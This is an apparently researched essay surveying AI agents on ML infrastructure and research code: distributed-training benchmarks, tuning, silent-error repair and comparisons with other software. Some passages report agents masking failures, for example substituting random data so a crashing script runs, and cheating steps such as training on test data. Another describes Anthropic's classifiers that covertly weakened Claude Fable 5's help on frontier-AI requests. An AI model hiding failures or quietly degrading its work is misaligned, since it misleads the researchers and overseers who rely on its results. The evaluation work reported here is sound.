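*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan et al., 2026) tested whether agents can make the kind of changes engineers make to this software. It used 36 large changes that developers had added to Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl (a reinforcement learning framework). The average change covers 1,818 lines in 17 files, and 20 of the 36 need several GPUs to run. The agent got the old code, a description of what the new version had to do, and up to 2.5 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

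Deng and colleagues added hidden tests because the projects' own tests were weak. Fifteen of the changes were supposed to save time, memory or communication, and 13 of these had no test of the saving. One hidden test, for example, counts the numbers a program sends between chips and rejects a version that sends 65,536 when only 655 have changed. An agent had to pass everything the developers' own version passed:

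| Model | Training (19 tasks) | Reinforcement learning (7) | Serving (10) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.6% | 42.9% | 10.0% | 38.9% |
| HY4 preview | 42.1% | 57.1% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 28.6% | 10.0% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.1% | 28.6% | 10.0% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.6% | 57.1% | 10.0% | 30.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.3% | 42.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% |

These scores are far below the 90% or more that the best models score when repairing ordinary software. But the tasks are much larger and the grading is stricter, so the gap can't be attributed to distributed training alone. Every model did worse on serving software than on training software. The test also left out some of the strongest models, since none of the six was a Claude model or one of OpenAI's Astra models.

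The failures looked much like those in any large codebase. Among five of the models, 48% of submissions contained code that didn't fit the program around it, for instance by breaking a function that other files call. When the code computed wrong values, the cause was always a wrong algorithm, not a loss of precision alone. This surprised Deng and colleagues, who find precision the harder part in their own work. Agents also wrote thousands of their own checks, but fewer than 2% measured memory, time or data traffic.

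Deng and colleagues then wrote general advice for the agents, such as comparing each new calculation with a simple version of the formula. With this advice, GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten of the training tasks instead of eight. It had only one attempt at each task, so the difference could be luck.

Running the benchmark once takes several hundred GPU-hours. That is practical for a test, but training a model to do this work with reinforcement learning would require many more attempts.

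Agents do better when they have an exact result to copy. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents write training software from an empty repository, each version for one model and one type of chip. The system first trained the model with an established framework such as Megatron-LM and recorded the gradients, optimizer state and other intermediate values. The agent's software had to reproduce these values bit for bit. The agent could then change the calculations to gain speed, as long as real training runs stayed equally good.

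In all seven settings, the agents' code used the chips 4.7 to 33.2% more efficiently than the established framework. In one case, it overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours. The agents had an easier job than Megatron-LM's developers, whose software has to support many models and chips. The largest run used 32 chips, and none of the seven settings used pipeline parallelism, so the experiment is weak evidence about runs on thousands of chips. It does show that an exact reference can offset much of the difficulty of checking this code.

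Results vary widely between language models. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), agents wrote distributed versions of models for up to 16 GPUs. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 11 programs with hints about the communication library, and 8 of them ran faster than PyTorch's own distributed version. Programs by two other language models ran at 20 to 50% of the PyTorch version's speed.

### Choosing the settings

Even with finished software, an engineer has to decide how to split the model, what to keep in memory and when the chips should communicate. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, gave this job to an agent at Amazon. The agent starts from a working configuration, changes a setting, runs a few training steps, reads the logs to see what the chips are waiting for and tries again. On two models, Fan and colleagues compared it with other methods that had the same budget. The table gives averages over three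 attempts:

| Method | Speed gain, MiniMax-M2 (64 GPUs) | Speed gain, GLM-4.5 (128 GPUs) | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 164% | 34% | 203 and 669 |
| TPE, skipping settings likely to run out of memory | 56% | 4% | 489 and 1,695 |
| TPE | 47% | 2% | 492 and 1,675 |
| Random search | 33% | 8% | 487 and 1,688 |
| OptiCo, language-model agents limited to 11 settings | 22% | 0% | 386 and 1,407 |

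On Karpathy's training script, where a day on one GPU was enough for almost 300 five-minute experiments, the classical tuner TPE did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In distributed training, TPE's budget allowed only 35 launches on one model and 20 on the other, and many of them failed. TPE learns only from scores, so it does worse when it can run few experiments. An agent can also use what it already knows about training and work out from a log why a run was slow. On GLM-4.5, the classical methods lost even though they could adjust all the settings that mattered. Limited feedback may therefore favor agents over blind search, even though it makes the agents' work harder.

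The logs' contribution is less clear. In a separate experiment on two smaller models, hiding the logs cut the average gain from 88% to 73% on one and from 49% to 48% on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The gain depended heavily on the starting configuration. The MiniMax-M2 configuration came from a reinforcement learning setup with twice as many GPUs, and the GLM-4.5 configuration was for an older chip. Hardware vendors had already tuned the configurations of two other models for the same chips, and the agent gained 7% on one and nothing on the other. Fan and colleagues also report an average speedup of 1.7 times over settings chosen by Amazon's experts, but they had developed the agent on those same models.

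The agents had instructions to turn on memory-saving options and retry any layout that ran out of memory, but they didn't always do so. Only one of the three GLM-4.5 attempts did this for the layout that turned out to be best. That attempt gained 55%, while the other two gained 22% and 25%.

### Making a large fault small

Wen and colleagues used an agent to look for faults before long training runs begin. The agent tested 13 combinations of a model and a framework by comparing separate parts of the training process with trusted references. It found 61 problems and traced 50 of them to the responsible code.

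In one case, a model trained normally on short texts, but ran out of memory on longer ones in a run across eight machines. The logs showed requests for hundreds of gigabytes without naming the operation responsible. The agent reproduced the error on a single machine in about three minutes, which ruled out the communication between machines as the cause. It then found the operation in the code. For b texts of L tokens each, with n stored attention entries per text, this operation needed

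(b · L) × (b · n) × 512 × 2 bytes

Because n grows with L, doubling the text length roughly quadruples the memory. The formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly, allowing for rounding. Finding the cause took one test of about half an hour on one machine, which cost roughly $12 at $3 per GPU-hour.

If most faults can be reproduced at a smaller scale like this, the cost of a test on 1,000 GPUs matters much less. But the largest configurations in this work used 16 machines with eight GPUs each, and 21 of the 61 problems first appeared in runs of the full training recipe. A fault that depends on the timing of 10,000 chips may not appear on eight chips. The count of 61 also leaves out any problems the agent missed. A person approved the agent's plans and confirmed each problem, so it is hard to say how the agent would do alone.

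Studies of other distributed software suggest that agents often lack information. In *DDBench* (2026), GLM 4.7 fixed 9.7% of the bugs on its own and 48.4% when given debugging context. But having more information available may not be enough. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems and found that the agents tended to focus too narrowly.

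Ordinary software can narrow down logs from thousands of machines before a language model reads them, which makes their volume less of an obstacle. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a program that looks for chips that never joined an exchange or always joined last. The program can analyze a job on more than 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds without a language model. *SIGMA* (2025) relies on healthy machines behaving alike, so an agent can concentrate on the few that differ.

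Even so, *ARGUS* (2026), which covers clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that engineers are still needed to confirm the root cause of a problem. In preliminary use, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The most impressive single case comes from Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

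The fault was well suited to an agent. The jobs crashed visibly, so Claude could see whether each change had worked. Most of them were probably small, because 10,000 jobs with 1,000 GPUs each would need 10 million GPUs. That let Claude test one setting after another with little compute, which it couldn't have done if the fault had appeared only in a single run on the whole cluster.

OpenAI staff say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI also reports that several teams saw attendance fall in 2026 at their office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that now gets those questions.

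Both accounts come from companies that sell the agents they praise, and neither gives the rate at which agents fail on faults of this kind. The crashing jobs at Anthropic are one example from its most open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded on 76% of those tasks in May 2026, as judged by another Claude, but Anthropic gives no separate rate for infrastructure faults. The two to three days are also an estimate of something that didn't happen. At OpenAI, better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions. The decline doesn't show how many questions involved distributed training, or whether the agents' answers were right. Researchers may have stopped asking people the easy questions while still taking the hardest faults to specialists.

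### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, because the companies' clusters are private and some public models come with restrictions. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that detect requests related to frontier language model development, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic says it does this to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards.

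At first, users couldn't see when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the original wording the day after the release. According to the passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), Anthropic planned to make the model less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or steering its internal activity, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon changed the policy. In its apps, an Opus model now answers instead and the user gets a notice. API requests fail with an explanation unless the developer has enabled switching to another model.

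The share of traffic is tiny, but a benchmark of distributed training consists almost entirely of the kind of request the classifiers target. None of the comparisons above used Fable 5, so the restriction doesn't explain their results. A future test would understate Fable 5's ability at this work if it counted blocked requests as failures or attributed Claude Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

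## Can models find errors that do not crash the program?

When Claude worked on crashing training jobs at Anthropic, it could see whether each change had fixed them. Silent errors give no such signal, because the program still finishes, only with worse results. The best agents can now repair a single planted error of this kind almost every time. They do much worse when a program contains several, largely because they rely on the score to decide whether they have finished.

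### Why a broken program keeps training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to compensate for a bug where possible. If one layer in ten never runs, the other nine still learn. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) gives other examples, such as a model that ignores its attention mask, or an optimizer created before the model's last layer was replaced, so that the new layer never changes.

In most software, somebody knows what the right output is. If a payroll program pays an employee twice, anyone who looks up the salary can see the mistake. But nobody knows in advance what loss a new model should reach. Suppose a model with sparse attention ends at a loss of 3.31 and one with standard attention ends at 3.28. Sparse attention may be slightly worse, or its mask may be off by one word, and the curves fit either explanation equally well.

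A well-documented example of such an error occurred in BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The software split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of the small normalization layers on each one. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in the optimizer limited the size of their gradients on the first GPU only, so they slowly drifted apart. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss looked normal and that the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating another error. Merging the copies and limiting the damage took nine more days. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

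Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and frameworks such as PyTorch accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. An agent that reads only the researcher's script would miss about two-thirds of these causes. Among silent errors in general, that share is probably lower, because 70 of the 88 cases come from GitHub bug reports, where people mostly report faults in shared libraries.

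### Overflow and rounding

Some silent errors come from the arithmetic itself. To save memory and time, ML programs store many of their numbers in 16 bits. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits determine how precise it is. The two common formats divide the bits differently, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, set out:

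| | FP16 | BF16 (bfloat16) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 5 | 8 |
| Mantissa bits | 10 | 7 |
| Largest number | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Gap between 1 and the next number | about 0.00098 | about 0.0078 |

FP16 runs out of range easily. Models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

If the scores are 12, 11 and 10, the first exponential is about 162,755. This is more than FP16 can hold, so the computer stores infinity. The sum of the exponentials is then infinite too, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation that uses a NaN produces another one, so a single update can fill the whole model with NaNs while the program keeps running.

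Subtracting the largest score from every score first prevents the overflow. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, exp(−12), so the probabilities don't change. The scores become 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. No exponential can now exceed 1. PyTorch's own softmax includes this step, but anyone who writes a new kernel or loss function has to remember to add it. A quick test may not reveal the omission, because a single exponential overflows only when its score is above about 11.09.

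BF16 covers a wide range of values but with little precision. If a weight is 1.0 and the optimizer adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 because the next number BF16 can represent is 1.0078. A thousand such updates should double the weight, but they leave it at 1. In FP16, each update would add about 0.00098, bringing the weight to about 1.98. The usual solution is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits and add the updates there. If a programmer forgets to do this, the larger updates still take effect and the loss still falls.

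### When training and inference software disagree

Rounding differences have recently caused problems in reinforcement learning for language models. One program, built for speed, generates the model's answers, and another computes gradients from them. Both use the same parameters, so their probabilities for each token should match. But they do the arithmetic differently, which leads to different rounding. As a result, the model is trained on answers drawn from slightly different probabilities than those the training program computes.

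These differences add up over a long answer. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference in log-probability of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If the differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the two programs' probabilities for a 1,000-token answer will typically differ by a factor of about 1.6 in BF16, but by less than 7% in FP16.

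Researchers first tried to correct for this mismatch in the algorithm. If π is the probability of an answer in the training program and μ its probability in the inference program, weighting each answer by π/μ removes the bias. Qi and colleagues report that weighting individual tokens didn't fully stabilize training, weighting whole answers made learning slow, and both methods added about 25% to the computation needed for training. They traced the mismatch to BF16. Switching to FP16 took a few lines of code and made training more stable with several algorithms and types of model.

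The mismatch isn't always so harmful. In the *Relax* experiment, training with FP16 reached a positive reward after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards were nearly the same.

BLOOM's developers had switched in the opposite direction, from FP16 to BF16. They had repeated loss explosions in FP16 and controlled them by switching and by limiting the size of the gradients. The bug that went unnoticed for ten days was in the BF16 optimizer's code for limiting gradients. An agent can't rely on a general rule about which format is safer, so it has to work out whether a particular run has too little range or too little precision.

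### From symptom to cause

The same symptom can have several causes, so an engineer looks for a test that would come out differently for each one:

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | Overflow, or the logarithm of zero | Repeat the step in 32 bits, which usually cures only the overflow |
| Loss spike | Faulty chip, corrupt batch or too large an update | Replay the same steps on other chips, then without the suspect batch |
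| Slow drift or early plateau | Parameters missing from the optimizer, or copies that have diverged | Compare the weights before and after one step, and between chips |
| Loss that is too good | A model that can see later words, or test data in the training set | Change a later word and check whether earlier predictions change |

To diagnose a loss spike, the engineer goes back to the last checkpoint before it and replays the same batches in the same order on different chips. If the spike disappears, the original hardware is the most likely cause. If it returns, the engineer replays the run without the suspected batch. Lowering the learning rate often removes the spike, but it can do so whatever the cause, so its success is poor evidence of what went wrong.

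Faulty chips are particularly hard to catch. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 ByteDance study of GPUs that silently produce wrong numbers, reports that these chips often pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. ByteDance's diagnosis system therefore replays the exact work and data that triggered the failure, and it has dealt with 40 incidents in production.

Other tests take little compute and can be run before training starts. A classifier that hasn't learned anything should give each of its C classes about the same probability, so its loss should be close to ln C, or about 2.3 for ten classes. A working model should also be able to memorize a single batch. Swapping one image in a batch for another shouldn't change the predictions for the remaining images. Gwardys used this test to find a real bug in a published image model, whose predictions for an image depended on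 which other images were in the batch.

### How much ordinary software can catch

An agent can also find silent errors by running programs built to detect them. Gwardys's torchtest2 runs 18 checks on one batch of data, and the median check takes a second. On 191 models from families not used in its development, torchtest2 detected 78% of the silent bugs Gwardys had planted, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training.

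But among real bugs, only 3 of 28 silent PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 from Jiang and colleagues' public collection were of a kind that a check before training could reveal. Planted bugs can make a detector look much better than it would be in practice, and most tests of language models also use planted bugs.

Jiang and colleagues' program, TrainCheck, records working programs as they run and infers rules that always held in them, such as that certain weights stay identical on every GPU. It then monitors a new training run for violations of these rules. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step of the fault, including the BLOOM bug. Detectors that monitored only measures such as the loss and accuracy caught 2 of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether.

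TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. But a single program can break many rules. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the real bug and 48 were irrelevant, often because the rules came from a different type of model. Jiang and colleagues write that they could dismiss the irrelevant ones quickly. A language model is well suited to sorting through such a list. TrainCheck also can't inspect code written in CUDA or detect a badly chosen learning rate.

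### Repairing planted bugs

The largest direct test of language models comes from Google. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had an agent plant bugs in 22 working repositories, each built for a Kaggle contest. Other agents then had to repair them without seeing the original code. A repair counted only if the score returned to at least 99% of its original level and a language model judged that the agent had fixed every bug. These are the shares of repositories that some of the models fully repaired:

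| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on planted bugs | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% |

Each repository accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The steep fall from one bug to ten is real, though, and it is larger than it would be if the model fixed each bug independently. With a 95.5% chance of fixing each bug, Opus 5.5 would then fix all ten about 63% of the time, but it did so only 13.6% of the time.

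The score seems to be part of the reason. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 still recovered 92% of the original score on average, so it often had little sign that anything was left to fix. In a larger set of repositories with about ten altered passages each, Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69% of runs but fixed the verified bugs in only 53%. Agents can also raise the score through changes unrelated to the bugs. After Opus 5.5 repaired a single bug, its versions ranked on average at the 57th percentile of the original contests, compared with the 49th for the bug-free repositories. Such improvements could easily hide a remaining bug.

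Every model did worse on bugs that left the validation score unchanged and only corrupted the final predictions. In one example, the program shifted its labels by one position, and the test score fell to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953. Models did worst on the most realistic bugs, which tended to be plausible but poor choices, such as throwing away too many examples of one class. Such code looks correct, so an agent has to run an experiment to find out that the choice is bad.

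Models find well-known bugs more easily. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had one of Meta's models build a test from real silent errors, including some from TrainCheck's collection. An early version included a missing call to zero_grad, a well-known mistake that lets gradients from earlier steps accumulate, and the models solved nearly everything. The researchers then told the agent building the test to use jobs lasting several hours and complete files instead of excerpts. On the resulting version, three models, none of them among the strongest, scored between 49 and 64 out of 100, compared with 84 to 88 on a version built without this advice. Each version had only ten tasks, and the researchers selected the valid version on which one of the models scored lowest, so luck probably made both look harder than they were.

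*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) places the error in a network's weights instead of its code. The agent receives a trained network in which somebody has changed up to 3% of the weights, for instance by mixing up the order in which one layer reads another's outputs. It has 25 minutes and can run the network on 50 batches, but it can't retrain anything. Nobody tells the agent that the weights have changed, but it does see the score of a healthy network with the same design. That score makes the task easier than most real cases, where nobody has one for comparison.

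GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and solved 73% of the 42 problems. GPT-6.2 Sol solved 35%, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 21%, and no model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem. Most agents found the changed weights but failed at a later step. Each network had two or three faults, and undoing only one recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. Agents often made a correct repair, saw little or no improvement and reversed it.

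In Wu and colleagues' test, agents probably stopped too early because the score had recovered, whereas here they gave up correct repairs because the score had not recovered. Both mistakes come from relying on the score instead of understanding the fault. More time helped a lot with Faro and colleagues' problems. On a subset of nine, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

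Training also helps. A small model fully repaired none of the 22 repositories with ten bugs until Wu and colleagues trained it on thousands of bugs planted in other repositories. It then fully repaired four, one more than Opus 5.5. Its reward depended partly on how many bugs it fixed, so continuing to fix them after the score had recovered increased its reward. Planting errors provides an automatic score that silent errors in real experiments lack, but real errors may not resemble planted ones.

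### Errors that agents make themselves

Silent errors are more of a concern when models write code quickly. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes asking a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, to set up some experiments. It wrote and debugged the scripts and launched the jobs in 15 minutes for less than a dollar. The same work would have taken him or a student a day or two. The experiments were still running when he wrote this, so his account shows that the code ran but not whether the results were right.

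An agent trying to get a program running can turn a visible error into a silent one. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a test, repeated regularly with new models, in which they are asked to reproduce an old paper on evolving 3D shapes whose original code was only about 500 lines long. The models have improved a lot, but they still pursue wrong explanations when debugging and make false assumptions to get around a failure. For example, if a file won't load and the agent substitutes random numbers, the program no longer crashes but the experiment is worthless.

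There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in ordinary research. The bugs that misled Grok 4.5 in the speedrun are only a hint. Measuring the rate properly would require a line-by-line audit of a large sample of agents' experiments, including those whose results looked fine.

A related test measures whether models can spot cheating in records of automated research. Li and colleagues collected 169 records, each with at least one command that raised the score illegitimately, such as training on the test data. In 128 of them, a language model had inserted the cheating afterwards. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat, and the model being tested had to identify it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of 65 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that are cheats with the share of cheats found. A model that flags two commands,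 one of them the record's only cheat, gets 67 for that record.

Deliberate cheating and honest mistakes both produce a believable number that depends on an invalid step. An agent checking its own work for mistakes would therefore face much the same search as one looking for cheating. It might also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, which is a reason to have a different model do the checking.

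### Is this work suited to agents?

Finding silent errors is arguably the part of ML coding least suited to automation. It lacks the immediate, reliable score that made agents so effective at writing kernels. The final loss may not be known for weeks, and it may look normal despite an error. Models also have few public accounts of failed runs to learn from. The most valuable skill may be doubting results that look good, and the agents in these tests accepted such results too readily.

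There is a strong case that models can find these errors once somebody has noticed a problem. Diagnosis is then largely a matter of reading long logs, changing one thing at a time and rerunning a small version of the program, which an agent can do all night. Wen and colleagues' agent worked this way when it searched training software for faults. Opus 5.5's success with single bugs also suggests that an agent does well when a fault is known to exist and repairing it changes the agent's score.

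Noticing the problem is therefore the harder part to automate, and these benchmarks barely test it. Nearly all of them contain only faulty programs, networks or records, so they can't measure how often an agent would flag one that has no errors. Such false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 experiments contain a silent error, and an agent catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the experiments without errors. It would flag 40 faulty experiments and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right.

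This would be acceptable for small experiments. Repeating a five-minute run costs about 25 cents at $3 per GPU-hour, so checking all 135 warnings would cost about $34. But pausing a 1,000-GPU run for an hour to investigate a warning costs $3,000, even if the warning is wrong, so a company can let agents question every small experiment long before it can let them interrupt its largest runs.

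## How does ML research code compare with other software?

Many of the difficulties agents have with ML research code also exist in other fields. A climate simulation can finish without crashing and still give the wrong answer, and a bank's forty-year-old code is as private as any AI company's training system. ML research code is unusually easy to automate only if most other software has more of these difficulties, or worse ones.

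The table rates three kinds of ML code and six kinds of other software on the five properties that could make code easy to automate:

| Software | Training-data coverage | Automatic score | Feedback cost | Context | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML experiment scripts | High: mostly standard Python and PyTorch | Medium: a loss for every run, but a noisy one | Medium: minutes to days on GPUs | Small: often a few files | Low, unless a silent error misleads the researcher |
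| GPU kernels | Low, especially for new chips | Strong: a known answer and a running time | Low: about a minute | Small: one operation | Low until a company uses the kernel |
| Distributed training code | Low: leading systems are private | Medium: good if reference values exist | High: over $1,000 for some tests | Large, and partly unwritten | High: weeks of lost computation |
| Web applications | High: very common in public code | Medium: tests cover behavior, not design | Low: seconds | Small to large | Mostly low: a bad update is easy to undo |
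| Systems software with thorough tests | Medium to high, depending on the language | Strong: many exact tests | Low: minutes | Large | High: crashes and security holes |
| Mature open-source projects | High: the project itself is public | Medium: tests miss much of what maintainers want | Low: seconds to minutes | Large, and partly in maintainers' heads | Medium: maintainers review changes |
| Old company code | Low: private, often in old languages | Weak: few tests | Medium: hard to run outside the company | Large and poorly documented | High: payments and customer records |
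| Embedded and safety-critical code | Low: mostly private | Medium: strict requirements, but only partial tests | High: some tests need the device | Large: includes the hardware | Very high: injuries |
| Scientific simulation | Low: many small, specialized fields | Weak: often no known answer | Medium to high: seconds to weeks | Large: includes the science | High: false conclusions |

The ratings for web applications, old company code and embedded software are based on how people usually build and test them, not on measurements of agents. By these ratings, web applications are at least as easy to automate as ML experiment scripts. Both have plenty of public examples, but a web developer can see the effect of a change in seconds. ML scripts look much easier to automate than old company code or embedded software such as a pacemaker's, where a mistake can kill someone.

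### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, in which programmers have to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May.

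He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and agents turned the result into a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, about 64 copies of Claude translated the rest in parallel. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to find faults in it. The agents then fixed compiler errors and test failures until everything passed on six platforms.

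Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig version. Willison considers this crucial to the project's success. On one Linux system, the tests make 1,386,826 checks, or about 2.6 for each line of the original program. The port cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At 2,000 hours each and $150 an hour, that would cost $900,000.

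The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step ended up inside a check that Rust includes only in test versions of a program, so the test version worked but the released version skipped the step.

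Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything. The tests can show that the new program behaves like the old one only where somebody wrote a test, so the port can carry over untested faults. One of the 19 regressions involved an indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Neither man is neutral, since Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and Kelley has fallen out with him. But Kelley accepts that the port worked, though he hadn't thought the technology was ready for this.

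The high scores in Erlang and Haskell that Dobrovolskii and colleagues measured are better evidence than Bun that good tests can make up for an unpopular language, because the models had to write the less common language. For Bun, the models only had to read Zig, and they wrote Rust, which has plenty of public code.

Bun is better evidence for the value of an exact specification, and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* provides more. In it, agents have to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original code was probably in the models' training data, but they also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of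 having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to have memorized.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* generalizes from cases like these to software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. It estimates that, as of March 2026, public models could complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person between a month and several years. The models could complete 90% only when the tasks would take a person hours or days.

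These figures may overstate the difficulty of the work, because many huge tasks consist of small ones that a large team could divide among people who know little about the whole. Bun's files averaged 370 lines, and an agent could translate one by following the guide. A few ML tasks have the same structure. The agents that He and colleagues used to write new training software had recorded values to reproduce bit for bit. But a researcher with a new idea has no older program that already gives the right answer.

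### Developers who know their own code

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks from these projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

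The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

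METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

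A few missing tasks can make a large difference to a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no benefit. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made time hard to measure.

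The second trial doesn't support the idea that AI helps more with small, new codebases like those of many ML experiments. We might expect it to, because mature projects demand a lot of context. But the new developers' projects included smaller and less mature ones, and their measured gain was lower than the original group's. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may have withheld different kinds of tasks.

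Passing the tests is also not enough in a mature project. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If this were still true of newer models, maintainers would accept fewer than half of Claude Fable 5's changes, despite its score of 95%. Research scripts have an advantage here, since a script that its author deletes a week later can be messy as long as it is correct, because nobody has to maintain it.

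### Scientific software

Simulations and data-analysis programs, like ML research code, can run without errors and still give false results. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 tasks from 98 projects in 20 fields, with chemistry and materials science contributing the most. In one task, a program should calculate the same energy from two descriptions of the same crystal. In another, renumbering the atoms in a molecule must not change its calculated symmetry.

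The agent can run some of the tests while it works. Others stay hidden and try different scales, orderings and limiting cases, so that a repair has to follow the scientific rule and not only fix the example. An agent solves a task if it passes every hidden test. Three of the models also took Deng and colleagues' test of changes to ML infrastructure, such as training frameworks:

| Model | Average score on visible tests | Scientific tasks solved | ML infrastructure tasks solved |
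|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 47.9% | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 42.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 40.3% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 35.3% | 30.6% |

Judged by the visible tests alone, an agent would appear to have solved nearly every task. Claude Opus 5 did far worse on the ML research tasks than on ordinary software, where it scored 89.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but part of that gap comes from the research tasks' stricter hidden tests.

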